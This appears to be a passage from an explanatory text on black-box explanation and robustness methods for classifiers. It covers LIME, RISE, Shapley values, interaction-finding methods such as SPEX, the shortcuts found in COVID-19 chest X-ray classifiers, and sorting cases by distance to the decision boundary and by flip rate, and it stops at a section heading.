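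In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, ResNet-50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "sheep" highlighted the white sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the black one. They suggest that the training photographs contained few black sheep. This is plausible but can't be confirmed from the masks.

Petsiuk and colleagues also tested RISE with a deletion test like the one for the breast scans, in which a lower score is better. On ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108, LIME 0.122 and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal workings, 0.123. The comparison with LIME was unequal because RISE used 8,000 masked pictures and LIME used 1,000. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanations for object detectors, calls RISE's maps noise-free, but Petsiuk and colleagues show several that mark specks in the background as important, which they attribute partly to using a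 limited sample of masks.

### Fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, which has already come up several times, also hides random parts of one input, but summarizes the results in a different way. It fits a *surrogate model*, a simple, readable model that imitates the opaque one. Its name stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro and colleagues set it out like this:

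1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words or patches of similar pixels.
2. Remove random subsets of the parts and record the classifier's score for each altered input.
3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the scores, using no more than a set number of parts. The coefficient of each part is its importance in this case.

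The fit minimizes the weighted squared error between the classifier $f$ and the linear model $g$:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 \qquad\qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered input, $z'$ is the list of parts it still contains, and $D$ is its distance from the original. The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and therefore which inputs count as "around" the case.

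The choice of width matters a good deal. Suppose the investigator submits every combination of hidden answers for the same loan applicant, and fits a linear model with a constant term. If all the combinations count equally, the job, the savings and the payment record each get a coefficient of 0.25. If each hidden answer divides the weight by four, they get 0.64. Here are these results next to those of the earlier procedures:

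| Procedure | Job, savings, no missed payments (each) | Address, home, phone (each) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the answer | 1 | 0 |
| Random masks | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Linear model, equal weights | 0.25 | 0 |
| Linear model, close cases weighted more | 0.64 | 0 |

Giving close cases still more weight would raise 0.64 towards 1, the result of changing one answer alone. The investigator can also check how well each model imitates the lender's decision on the unaltered applicant. The lender approves this applicant, so the correct output is 1. The equally weighted model outputs 0.5, and the model that gives close cases more weight outputs 0.9.

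All four rows rank the same three features highest, but on real classifiers the methods often disagree about the order. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method makes assumptions, and that anyone who reports a ranking should report the assumptions too.

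When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable classifiers that used at most ten words per review, it recovered over 90% of those words. But LIME's linear model can't represent a classifier that is strongly nonlinear near the case being explained. A list of image patches also can't explain why a classifier calls sepia photographs "retro", because the sepia tone covers the whole image.

Their best-known demonstrations concern features that a classifier shouldn't be using. They trained a classifier to tell messages in a Christian newsgroup from messages in an atheist one, and it classified 94% of held-out messages correctly. Using LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were atheist. When they tried the classifier on religious and atheist websites, its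 accuracy was only 57%. When they trained a version without many of these words, accuracy fell to 89% on the newsgroups but rose to 69% on the websites.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained another classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They wanted to know whether people could spot the fault. People sometimes wrongly cite the fault as an accident that LIME uncovered.

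### An accidental feature in chest X-rays

The tank story in Dix's *Black-Box Techniques* supposedly describes a real accident, but Dix calls it an "old example" and gives no source, so it can't serve as evidence that perturbation finds such accidents. The classifiers that researchers built in 2020 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays are a much better example.

Several of these classifiers had learned from two collections of images, one containing all the patients with COVID-19 and the other all those without it. Any consistent difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering on the film, would then separate the two groups of patients perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) suspected that the classifiers had learned to tell the collections apart.

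They trained networks of the same type on a similar mixture of 408 images of COVID-19 patients, mostly taken from the figures of scientific papers, and 112,120 images of other patients from a single American hospital. They trained a second group of networks on images from the Valencia region of Spain, where the positive and negative images came from more similar sources. Then they tested each group on the other's images.

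They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. The two groups of networks scored 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own sources, and 0.76 and 0.70 on images from each other's sources. Their advantage over guessing fell by about half, though the university's Allen School (2021) reported that accuracy itself had fallen by half.

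A drop like this could have other causes. A simpler network and a logistic regression did no better, which counts against the idea that large networks are especially prone to learning accidental patterns. "Positive" might also have meant different things in the two sources, because the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests and some of those patients may have had clear lungs. DeGrave and colleagues relabelled the images so that only patients with signs of the disease on the X-ray counted as positive, and the gap remained.

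They made saliency maps to find out what the networks were using, with a method that needs access to a network's internals. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the picture, the diaphragm, and the small markers radiologists use to tell the patient's left side from the right. These markers looked different in the two collections.

A perturbation then tested the suspicion. DeGrave and colleagues took one positive and one negative image and swapped their markers. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The networks' output is in log odds, where 0 means an even chance and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7:

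| Change | Before | After | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 | −4.77 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last column follows from the p-values they report. They moved the shoulders because patients' shoulders tended to be higher in the positive images.

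In the second row, the marker raised the estimated chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to almost exactly one in two. But if the network called a patient positive only above 50%, none of these changes would have altered the label. An auditor who saw only labels could have made the same swaps and concluded that the markers didn't matter. These results are for individual images, so they show that the networks could use the markers but give little evidence of how often the markers decided a case.

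DeGrave and colleagues go further and conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. They base this partly on the drop in performance on unfamiliar images and partly on the fact that some shortcuts would work on those images too. For instance, networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray wherever the image comes from, so sex would help in both collections if more men than women in each had COVID-19. This is a good reason not to treat a test at a second hospital as proof that a network is sound. But they argue only about what could have contributed to the performance, and did not measure how much of it came from the lungs.

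DeGrave's team rebuilt the published classifiers from their descriptions because the original researchers had mostly shared instructions rather than the trained networks. The team audited hundreds of versions to allow for chance variation in training, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of such classifiers was probably rare or nonexistent.

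*Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes Bassi and Attux's attempt to reduce bias with a network that isolated the lungs before classifying them. The network's maps matched the areas that radiologists consider important, but its results still showed a bias towards the source of the images.

Other researchers have looked for shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, from 2023, describes networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell the positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut is present. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early open collection put together by computer scientists, but neither difference in three collections curated by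 medical professionals. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts. A review a year into the pandemic found no COVID-19 imaging models fit for clinical use. In 2025, *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gave shortcut learning as a major reason for this and warned that adding more data does not necessarily help.

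## Features that matter only in combination

The lender approves applicants who answer yes to at least three of the five questions that count. If an applicant answers yes to all five, reversing any one answer leaves four, so the lender still approves. A test that changes one feature at a time therefore gives all five answers a score of zero, even though they are the whole reason for the approval. The phone contract, which the lender ignores, also scores zero.

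Reversing any two answers also leaves the decision unchanged, but reversing any three changes it. There are ten ways to choose the three, and an investigator can discover their combined effect only by changing several answers at once.

### Two small rules

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has feature A or feature B. If an applicant has both, removing either one doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough for approval. The approval is *overdetermined*, meaning that it has more than one sufficient reason, and changing one feature at a time reveals none of them.

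A different problem arises if the lender approves only applicants who have exactly one of A and B. Reversing either answer always changes the decision, so single changes detect both features. But A helps applicants who lack B and harms those who have it. If all four combinations are equally common, the lender approves half of the applicants with A and half of those without, so comparing approval rates would make A look irrelevant. A linear model like LIME's, fitted with equal weight on all four combinations, would also give both features a coefficient of zero.

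### Averaging over every order

The most popular remedy comes from game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. With a classifier, the features are the members and the output is the proceeds:

1. Start from a baseline in which every feature counts as absent.
2. Put in the applicant's real answers one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one changes the output.
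3. Do the same for every possible order, and average the changes for each feature.

In symbols, the Shapley value of feature $i$ among $n$ features is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$$

where $S$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order, and $v(S)$ is the output when only those features are present.

For "A or B", the first feature added raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2. For the applicant with five yeses and a baseline with none, the third yes added secures approval. Each yes comes third in 24 of the 120 orders, so each gets 1/5. The phone contract never changes the output, so it gets 0. The method therefore works in these cases, where changing one feature at a time failed. SHAP, probably the best-known explanation program besides LIME, uses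 Shapley values, as do several others of the 26 methods that Covert and colleagues compared.

Shapley values add up to the difference between the output for the case and the output for the baseline, so their total depends on the baseline. If absent answers come from random applicants who are equally likely to say yes or no to each question, the approval rate is 50% and each of the five answers gets 0.1. If 80% of applicants say yes to each question, the rate is 94% and each answer gets about 0.01, even though the applicant and the lender's rule are the same.

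Conditional replacement, which draws missing values only from cases that match on the features present, can give credit to a feature the classifier ignores. Sarpong and Commey note that it gives the same Shapley values as marginal replacement only when the features are independent. The earlier classifier, which approves anyone with at least 20 years in work, approves three of the five applicants in the example, including the forty-year-old with 22 years. Its output for that applicant is 1 and its average output is 0.6, so the applicant's Shapley values sum to 0.4. Marginal replacement assigns all of this to years in work, but conditional replacement assigns half to age, because age determines years in work in that small table. An auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the classifier uses age.

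### What the average hides

Even with an agreed baseline, very different rules can have the same Shapley values. Here are three rules for an applicant who has both A and B, with a baseline of neither:

| Approve if the applicant has | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
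| exactly one of them | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

For an applicant with both features, A and B have the same Shapley values under "A or B" as under "A and B", even though losing one feature leads to refusal only under "A and B". Likewise, the five answers on the loan form would get 1/5 each whether the lender required at least one yes or all five. Under "exactly one", each feature gets zero because it adds 1 when it comes first and subtracts 1 when it comes second, yet reversing either one would turn the refusal into an approval.

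The last column distinguishes the three rules. It measures the *interaction* between A and B, which is how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

$$f(\text{both}) - f(A) - f(B) + f(\text{neither})$$

An interaction of zero means the features' effects add up. In the first two rows, a negative value shows that the features can replace each other, and a positive value shows that they work only together. In the last row, the value is negative because each feature cancels the other's effect.

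Testing every combination takes too much computation, since 30 yes/no features already have more than a billion combinations. An investigator can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of feature orders. With 400 orders, an estimate of 1/5 would typically be off by about 0.02. Interactions are harder to estimate because there are so many. A 1,000-word review has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million triples, so any workable method has to skip most of them.

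### Shuffling features in groups

One way to reduce the computation is to look only for which features belong together. *A Peek into the Black Box* (Henelius, Puolamäki and colleagues, 2014) describes GoldenEye, a program that shuffles features in groups. Each case receives all of a group's values from one other case, and separate groups are shuffled independently. The program then measures *fidelity*, the share of cases whose label stays the same.

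If a classifier approves applicants who have exactly one of A and B, the two features matter only in combination. Assume all four combinations are equally common, and that answers are shuffled only within the approved group and within the refused group. Shuffling A and B together gives each applicant a pair of answers that led to the same decision, so fidelity is 100%. When they are shuffled separately, it falls to 50%. The rule doesn't use whether an applicant has a phone contract, so shuffling that answer on its own doesn't lower fidelity.

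GoldenEye starts with all the features in one group and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers fidelity the least, until fidelity falls below a threshold. It obtains this threshold by shuffling every feature separately. The features whose separation caused the fall form a group, and the search starts again from there. Finally, GoldenEye checks which ungrouped features it can discard.

This is a greedy search, which takes the best step available each time and may miss the best overall grouping, but it takes much less work than testing every grouping. There are 115,975 ways to group ten features, while the first pass needs at most about 55 tests, each of which runs the whole dataset through the classifier.

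Shuffling tests before GoldenEye could show that a classifier used interactions but not which features took part. Henelius and his co-workers tried GoldenEye on 26 real datasets with 15 kinds of learning algorithm. They stress that the groups it finds reflect both the classifier and the data, so the same classifier could produce different groups on another population. Overdetermined decisions are also harder to detect by shuffling. With the same mix of applicants and the rule "A or B", shuffling the two features separately leaves 92% of decisions unchanged.

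### Searching long inputs

A film review has too many words for this kind of search, and the important combinations are often short phrases. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score single words give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which wrongly suggests that each word is positive on its own, while SPEX identifies the double negative.

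Kang and colleagues assume that interactions are *sparse*, meaning that only a few have much effect on the output. They hide sets of words behind a placeholder and record the classifier's score each time. They choose the sets using error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. In their main experiments, this method sorts all possible interactions into 256 bins, in three different arrangements, and gives the total effect of the interactions in each bin. If large interactions are rare, many bins will contain just one of them. Further queries reverse an interaction's sign or leave it unchanged, depending on which words it includes, so the pattern of signs identifies those words. Their program then subtracts the interactions it has found and goes through the bins again.

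The result is a surrogate model made up of interactions. Kang and colleagues tested how well it predicted the score when random words or sentences were missing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average:

| Input | Queries per input | SPEX | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
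| Questions on a paragraph, 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Questions on several articles, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The first row is weak evidence for the usefulness of SPEX, since an eleven-word review has only 2,048 subsets and testing them all would take less computation. The second row is much stronger evidence, because the surrogate for the longest reviews needed only 82 interactions on average, far fewer than the number of words. SHAP scored below zero on every group of reviews longer than 31 words, but Kang and colleagues point out that Shapley values aren't designed for this kind of prediction.

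A random subset of a long review leaves out about half the words, so these figures measure how well the surrogate predicts the classifier's response to text with large gaps. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reviews with a few words changed. SPEX also requires an interface that returns scores.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of queries by also assuming that when a large set of words interacts strongly, smaller sets within it usually do too. They had observed this pattern in 20 samples from two tasks, where on average more than 80% of the sets made by dropping one member from a strong interaction were also strong. ProxySPEX hides random sets of words, fits a series of small decision trees to the classifier's scores, and extracts the interactions from the trees.

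On film reviews and captioned pictures, ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, but it ran only roughly three times faster on the reviews and five times faster on the pictures. Butler and colleagues also compared it with a linear model on four datasets, using between 4,096 and 16,384 queries for a 256-word review. ProxySPEX's predictions were 15% to 25% better on average.

They warn that the trees do worse when interactions are sparse but lack this nested structure. "Exactly one of A and B" is a pure example, because A and B interact strongly but neither has any average effect alone. A tree chooses one feature at a time to split the data on, and splitting on A alone brings no improvement. ProxySPEX could therefore miss this kind of rule if a classifier had learned one, even though such rules are what make interactions worth looking for.

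The evidence for both programs is still fairly narrow. *SPEX* reports that its method recovered more of the sentences people had marked as necessary for answering a question than rival interaction methods did. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the annotators marked these sentences as a flat list, which doesn't show whether they thought the sentences worked in combination. It also notes that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets.

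### When an attribution can't answer the question

Interactions make Shapley values hard to interpret even for two yes/no features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove something more general for continuous features such as income. Their theorems cover any attribution method with two properties:

- It is *complete*, so the scores add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the baseline.
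- It is *linear*, so if the classifier's score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the slope of a network's output along a path from the baseline to the case, and it needs access to the network's internals.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider two practical questions. A refused applicant may want to know whether raising or lowering a feature would help, and an auditor may want to know whether small changes to a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affect the output at all. They prove that no test based only on such a method's scores can guarantee a better answer than guessing, because the test's worst-case false-alarm rate is always at least as high as the detection rate it can guarantee.

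Suppose two classifiers use only income, and both give a certain applicant a score of 0.6. The first gives slightly richer people a higher score, and the second gives them a lower one. If both average 0.4 over the baseline population, then by completeness the attribution for income must be 0.2 in both. An applicant who took this positive number as advice to earn slightly more would raise their score under the first classifier but lower it under the second. The attribution depends partly on the classifier's scores for people far from this applicant, so changing those scores can produce any attribution without affecting the classifier's behaviour near the applicant.

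The theorems apply to attribution methods that satisfy two particular requirements, so Sarpong and Commey describe the result too broadly when they say it shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorems also assume a rich enough class of models, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models. They concern the worst case, so they don't show how often SHAP misleads people about the networks they actually train.

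Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They established the right answers by varying each feature directly, within 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the neighbourhood of a case sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The image tests were rather harsh, since each feature was a single pixel.

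*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives its own impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing outputs to groups of features instead of single ones. It also says that Bilodeau and colleagues offer no clear suggestions on where to go next, which is unfair, because they advise settling on the exact question and then testing it by querying the model.

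For the watermark, that means trying random values of the feature within the range of interest and checking whether any of them changes the output. This never flags a feature that has no effect. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, the auditor can also calculate the chance of missing a real effect. In the paper's example, the output changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in the input, and the auditor wants to know whether changes of up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By the paper's formula, five queries would detect such an effect of a single feature 92% of the time. For ten pixels that may act together, the auditor needs about 20,000 queries to detect it at least 90% of the time.

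## Central, boundary and penumbra cases defined

A refused applicant may care more about how close the decision was than about the classifier's key features. BB3, the sorting technique in Dix's kitbag, addresses this concern. The investigator generates many examples, perturbs each one, and calls it a *boundary case* if a small perturbation changes its class, a *penumbra case* if only a larger one does, and a *central case* if no perturbation does.

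Dix says only that penumbra cases "may also be useful". He proposed training a second, more readable program on the sorted examples. That program could learn from either boundary cases or penumbra cases, depending on how well it handles uncertainty.

Dix has used "penumbra", the partly shaded edge of a shadow, in two ways. In the kitbag, the penumbra begins where the boundary cases end. In the definition he wrote for his 2025 textbook, it covers any item close enough to the decision boundary that small changes to a few features might change its class, which the kitbag calls a boundary case. The later sense is arguably closer to the original image, but it provides no name for a case that keeps its class under small changes and loses it under larger ones. The kitbag's sense is better for sorting because it keeps those cases separate from boundary cases.

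BB3 is also ambiguous, because "small perturbations change the class" could mean that at least one does or that many do. The investigator measures the distance to the boundary on the first reading and the flip rate on the second.

### How many changes it takes

The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class:

$$d(x) = \min\{\,d_H(x, x') : f(x') \neq f(x)\,\}$$

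The investigator then sets two limits, one for small perturbations and one for large ones. A case is a boundary case if its distance is within the small limit, a penumbra case if it is beyond the small limit but within the large one, and a central case if it is beyond both.

For the loan classifier, which approves anyone with at least three yeses among the five answers that count, suppose that one change is small and two changes are large. The 32 possible patterns of those five answers then divide like this:

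| Yeses | Patterns | Changes needed to alter the decision | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 20 | 1 | boundary |
| 1 or 4 | 10 | 2 | penumbra |
| 0 or 5 | 2 | 3 | central |

Most patterns are boundary cases, but most real applicants may not be. In the earlier population, where 80% of applicants answer yes to each question, 26% are boundary cases, 42% are penumbra cases and 33% are central. An investigator who generates forms at random will therefore find a much larger share of boundary cases than one who samples the lender's actual applicants, even though both sort each form correctly.

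Checking one applicant thoroughly takes 21 queries after the first, because the form has six single changes and 15 pairs. A form with 30 yes/no answers would take 465, or 4,525 if the investigator also tried every set of three. Trying a few pairs at random is unreliable. For the applicant with four yeses, only six of the 15 pairs lead to refusal, so a single random pair would miss a refusal 60% of the time. Methods that search for the nearest change do better than random choice.

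### How often the label flips

The flip rate is the share of random perturbations that change a case's class. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich used a measure of this kind, averaged over a whole test set, to compare image classifiers. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, adapted it to single predictions:

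$$P(x) = \Pr\left[f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is a random perturbation from a distribution that the investigator chooses for the case $x$. To estimate the flip rate, the investigator draws perturbations from that distribution, submits the perturbed inputs to the classifier, and calculates the fraction that get a different label from $x$.

The distribution should describe what could really happen to the input, such as measurement or processing errors. Scher and Trügler let the distribution differ from case to case, since a temperature sensor may be noisier in hot weather than in cold. For a feature with a fixed set of possible values, they suggest a table giving the probability that each value turns into each of the others.

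For the loan form, suppose that each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest. The applicant with four yeses then loses approval in two ways. Errors may remove exactly two yeses without turning the one no into a yes, which has a probability of 0.0486 × 0.9, or they may remove three or four yeses, which has a probability of 0.0037. The total is about 4.7%. The same calculation for other approved applicants and other error rates gives:

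| Yeses | Distance to the boundary | Flip rate, 5% errors | Flip rate, 10% errors | Flip rate, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.9% | 22.5% | 34.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 5.8% |

Refused applicants with two, one and no yeses have the same flip rates as those with three, four and five.

Flip rate does not depend on whether the original label was right. Scher and Trügler see this as an advantage when the right answer is hard to establish. In their example, an insurer turns down a customer, who then challenges the decision. The insurer may be unable to prove that the classifier was correct, but it could show that slightly different data would have led to the same result.

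Many researchers use a measure closely related to flip rate, called *probabilistic robustness*. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the probability that the classifier gives the correct label after a random perturbation of limited size. For a case that the classifier originally labels correctly, this equals 1 minus the flip rate. But if a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog" and keeps that label under every perturbation, the flip rate and the probabilistic robustness are both zero. The paper also describes probabilistic robustness as the probability that the prediction stays unchanged, which is accurate only when the original prediction was correct. Flip rate is the better measure for sorting cases, because a classifier can mislabel a central case.

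### How many trials are enough

With 20 random trials at the 10% error rate, the applicant with four yeses has a 38% chance of showing no flip at all:

$$(1 - 0.047)^{20} \approx 0.38$$

An investigator who calls a case central when its label does not change in 20 trials would therefore wrongly class about 380 of every 1,000 such applicants as central. The same rule would wrongly class very few applicants with three yeses, who have only a 0.6% chance of keeping the same label in all 20 trials.

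A simple rule gives the most that an investigator can conclude from a run without flips. If the flip rate is $p$, the chance of no flips in $N$ trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After $N$ trials without a flip, the investigator can be 95% confident that the flip rate is below about $3/N$. For 20 trials the limit is about 15%, which hardly distinguishes a central case from a boundary case. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

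Running more trials creates a different problem if a central case is defined as one with no flips. When every answer has some chance of being wrong, any form can turn into any other, so every applicant's label will eventually flip. Even the applicant with five yeses has only an 8% chance of getting through 300 trials without a flip. A definition based on flip rate therefore needs a threshold above zero, such as 1%. An applicant with a flip rate of 0.9% is so close to that threshold that it takes tens of thousands of trials to determine reliably which side they fall on.

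In experiments on two standard datasets, Scher and Trügler perturbed each test case 10,000 times. At a flip rate of 4.7%, an estimate from that many trials would typically be off by 0.2 percentage points. Scher and Trügler warn that the method is bound to fail for inputs with many features, because exploring the whole area around a case would take far too many samples.

That warning seems too strong. It is right about finding every region where the label changes, but not about estimating a flip rate. A flip rate is a proportion, so the error in estimating it depends on the number of trials, not the number of features. A photograph with 150,000 pixel values needs no more trials than a loan form for the same precision. The harder part with photographs is describing the perturbations that could realistically occur.

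### When distance and flip rate disagree

In the table, loan applicants farther from the boundary have lower flip rates. This isn't true in general, because distance depends only on the nearest point where the label changes, while flip rate depends on all the perturbations that change the label and how likely each one is.

Scher and Trügler analyse a rule with two conditions, whose boundary forms a right angle. For instance, a lender might approve applicants only if their income and their savings are both above a minimum. Suppose that the recorded figures contain independent, normally distributed errors, and measure each applicant's margin in units of the typical error:

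| Applicant | Income margin | Savings margin | Decision | Distance | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0 | +3.0 | approve | 1.0 | 16% |
| B | +1.2 | +1.2 | approve | 1.2 | 22% |
| C | −1.0 | −1.0 | refuse | 1.4 | 3% |
| D | −1.5 | +3.0 | refuse | 1.5 | 7% |

B is farther from the boundary than A but more likely to flip, because an error in either figure could lead to B's refusal, whereas only an error in income could lead to A's. Among the refused applicants, C is closer to the boundary than D but less likely to flip, because C would be approved only if both figures had large errors in the right direction.

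The two measures can also disagree when the boundary is straight, if some errors are more likely than others. Suppose the lender gets its record of missed payments from a credit bureau that never makes mistakes, while each of the other answers is still wrong 10% of the time. Any applicant with exactly three yeses is one change from refusal. The flip rate is 24.7% if the answer on having a clean payment record is one of the two noes, but 15.6% if it is one of the three yeses, because then one of the yeses the applicant depends on cannot be wrong.

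Scher and Trügler found that the disagreement also occurs with trained classifiers. They compared distance with flip rate for a random forest that sorted irises into two species and a neural network with 32 numerical inputs, and the two measures ranked some test cases differently. How well the measures agreed depended on the size of the perturbations. There is no reason to expect the size that gives the best agreement to match the size of the errors that occur in practice, because the first depends on the classifier and the second on the application.

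Scher and Trügler's most realistic test used a neural network that predicted whether visibility at Graz airport in Austria would be above or below 10 kilometres. Its inputs were ten weather variables from a dataset that supplies a best guess and ten alternative estimates for each hour. The spread of those alternatives gave them a separate error distribution for each prediction, so they did not have to guess one. Many predictions had a flip rate close to zero, and none had a rate above 50%. An investigator couldn't have learned this from distances alone, because a distance doesn't show how likely an error of that size is.

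Worst-case and probabilistic robustness are still related. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared training methods across 229 models and found that training against worst-case perturbations usually improved probabilistic robustness too, but the reverse did not generally hold. This makes sense because moving the boundary away from a case in every direction also makes random crossings rarer, while a classifier with very few random crossings can still have one weak point nearby.

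Distance is a better measure than flip rate if someone may be looking for the smallest change that will get an application approved, because that person will aim for the nearest approved point. Flip rate is better for typing errors and faulty sensors.

### Choosing the thresholds

Neither BB3 nor the classifier determines what counts as a small or a large perturbation. Different limits sort the same 32 patterns in different ways:

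| Small means up to | Large means up to | Boundary | Penumbra | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 change | 2 changes | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 change | 3 changes | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 changes | 3 changes | 30 | 2 | 0 |

The lender has no central applicants once three changes are allowed. Any classifier that uses more than one label will also have no central cases if the large limit is high enough, because a large enough perturbation can turn any input into one with a different label. "Central" therefore means little unless the investigator reports the largest perturbation tried.

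Sorting cases by flip rate also requires thresholds. Suppose the investigator classifies cases with flip rates above 10% as boundary cases, those below 1% as central, and those in between as penumbra cases. At error rates of 5% or 10%, approved applicants with three, four and five yeses are boundary, penumbra and central cases respectively, as they were when sorted by distance. At an error rate of 20%, the applicant with four yeses becomes a boundary case and the applicant with five becomes a penumbra case.

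The intended use can give a reason to choose one threshold over another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues point out that many applications only need to keep the risk of a wrong label below an acceptable level. Scher and Trügler suggest that the insurer could have a person reassess its less robust decisions. The threshold would then depend partly on how many cases the staff can handle. In the population where 80% say yes to each question, a lender that reviewed every applicant within one change of the boundary would review about a quarter of the applications.

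The kind of perturbation matters as well as its size. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, tested two networks that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. The smaller, ResNet-18, labelled 90.68% of unaltered images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.03% for changes in colour strength, 66.03% for defocus and 40.20% for motion blur. An image could easily be a central case under colour changes and a boundary case under motion blur.

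They conclude that blur is harder for these networks than changes of colour. This conclusion depends on how strong they made each alteration, and there is no obvious way to equate an amount of blur with an amount of colour change. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a deliberately conservative estimate for when nobody knows what perturbations to expect.

### Boundary cases among existing records

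In *A Theory of the Mechanics of Information*, Hazard, Resnick and colleagues (2026) use "boundary case" in a different sense. They work for Howso, a software company whose system makes predictions directly from stored records by finding those most relevant to the case at hand. In their usage, a record's boundary cases are the nearby records at which the output, or some other chosen set of features, changes fastest. They picture the data as having plateaus, with the boundary cases just past the edges.

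For example, suppose a lender offers a 9% interest rate to an applicant who earns £30,000. Its archive contains a similar person who earns £32,000 and pays 6%, and another who earns £45,000 and pays 5.5%. The rate falls by 1.5 percentage points per £1,000 of income between the applicant and the first person, but by only about 0.2 between the applicant and the second. The first person is therefore the boundary case. BB3 could not sort these people without first dividing the interest rates into classes.

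Dix uses "boundary case" to describe the example under test, whereas Hazard and colleagues use it for another record to compare with that example. Their method returns as many top-ranked records as the user asks for, so even an applicant with five yeses, a central case by the earlier limits, would have boundary cases. The method could help someone who wants to see a real person with a different result. It also avoids impossible applicants and requires only records of past decisions, not permission to query the classifier. But if the records are sparse, the nearest person with a different result may be far from the point where the decision changes.

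Hazard and colleagues use a separate term, *boundary value*, for the smallest change in a single feature that alters the outcome. This is closer to what Dix meant, but it covers only one feature at a time. The loan applicant with three yeses has three boundary values, one for each yes. The applicant with four has none, although losing any two would lead to refusal.

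## Finding the decision boundary and measuring the distance to it

An applicant with three yes answers on the loan form is one change away from refusal, and an investigator can find that change by changing each of the six answers in turn. Trying every change is impossible for a photograph and slow for a form with hundreds of fields. A faster search starts from two inputs that the classifier puts in different classes, because the label must change somewhere between them.

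### Bisecting the path between two cases

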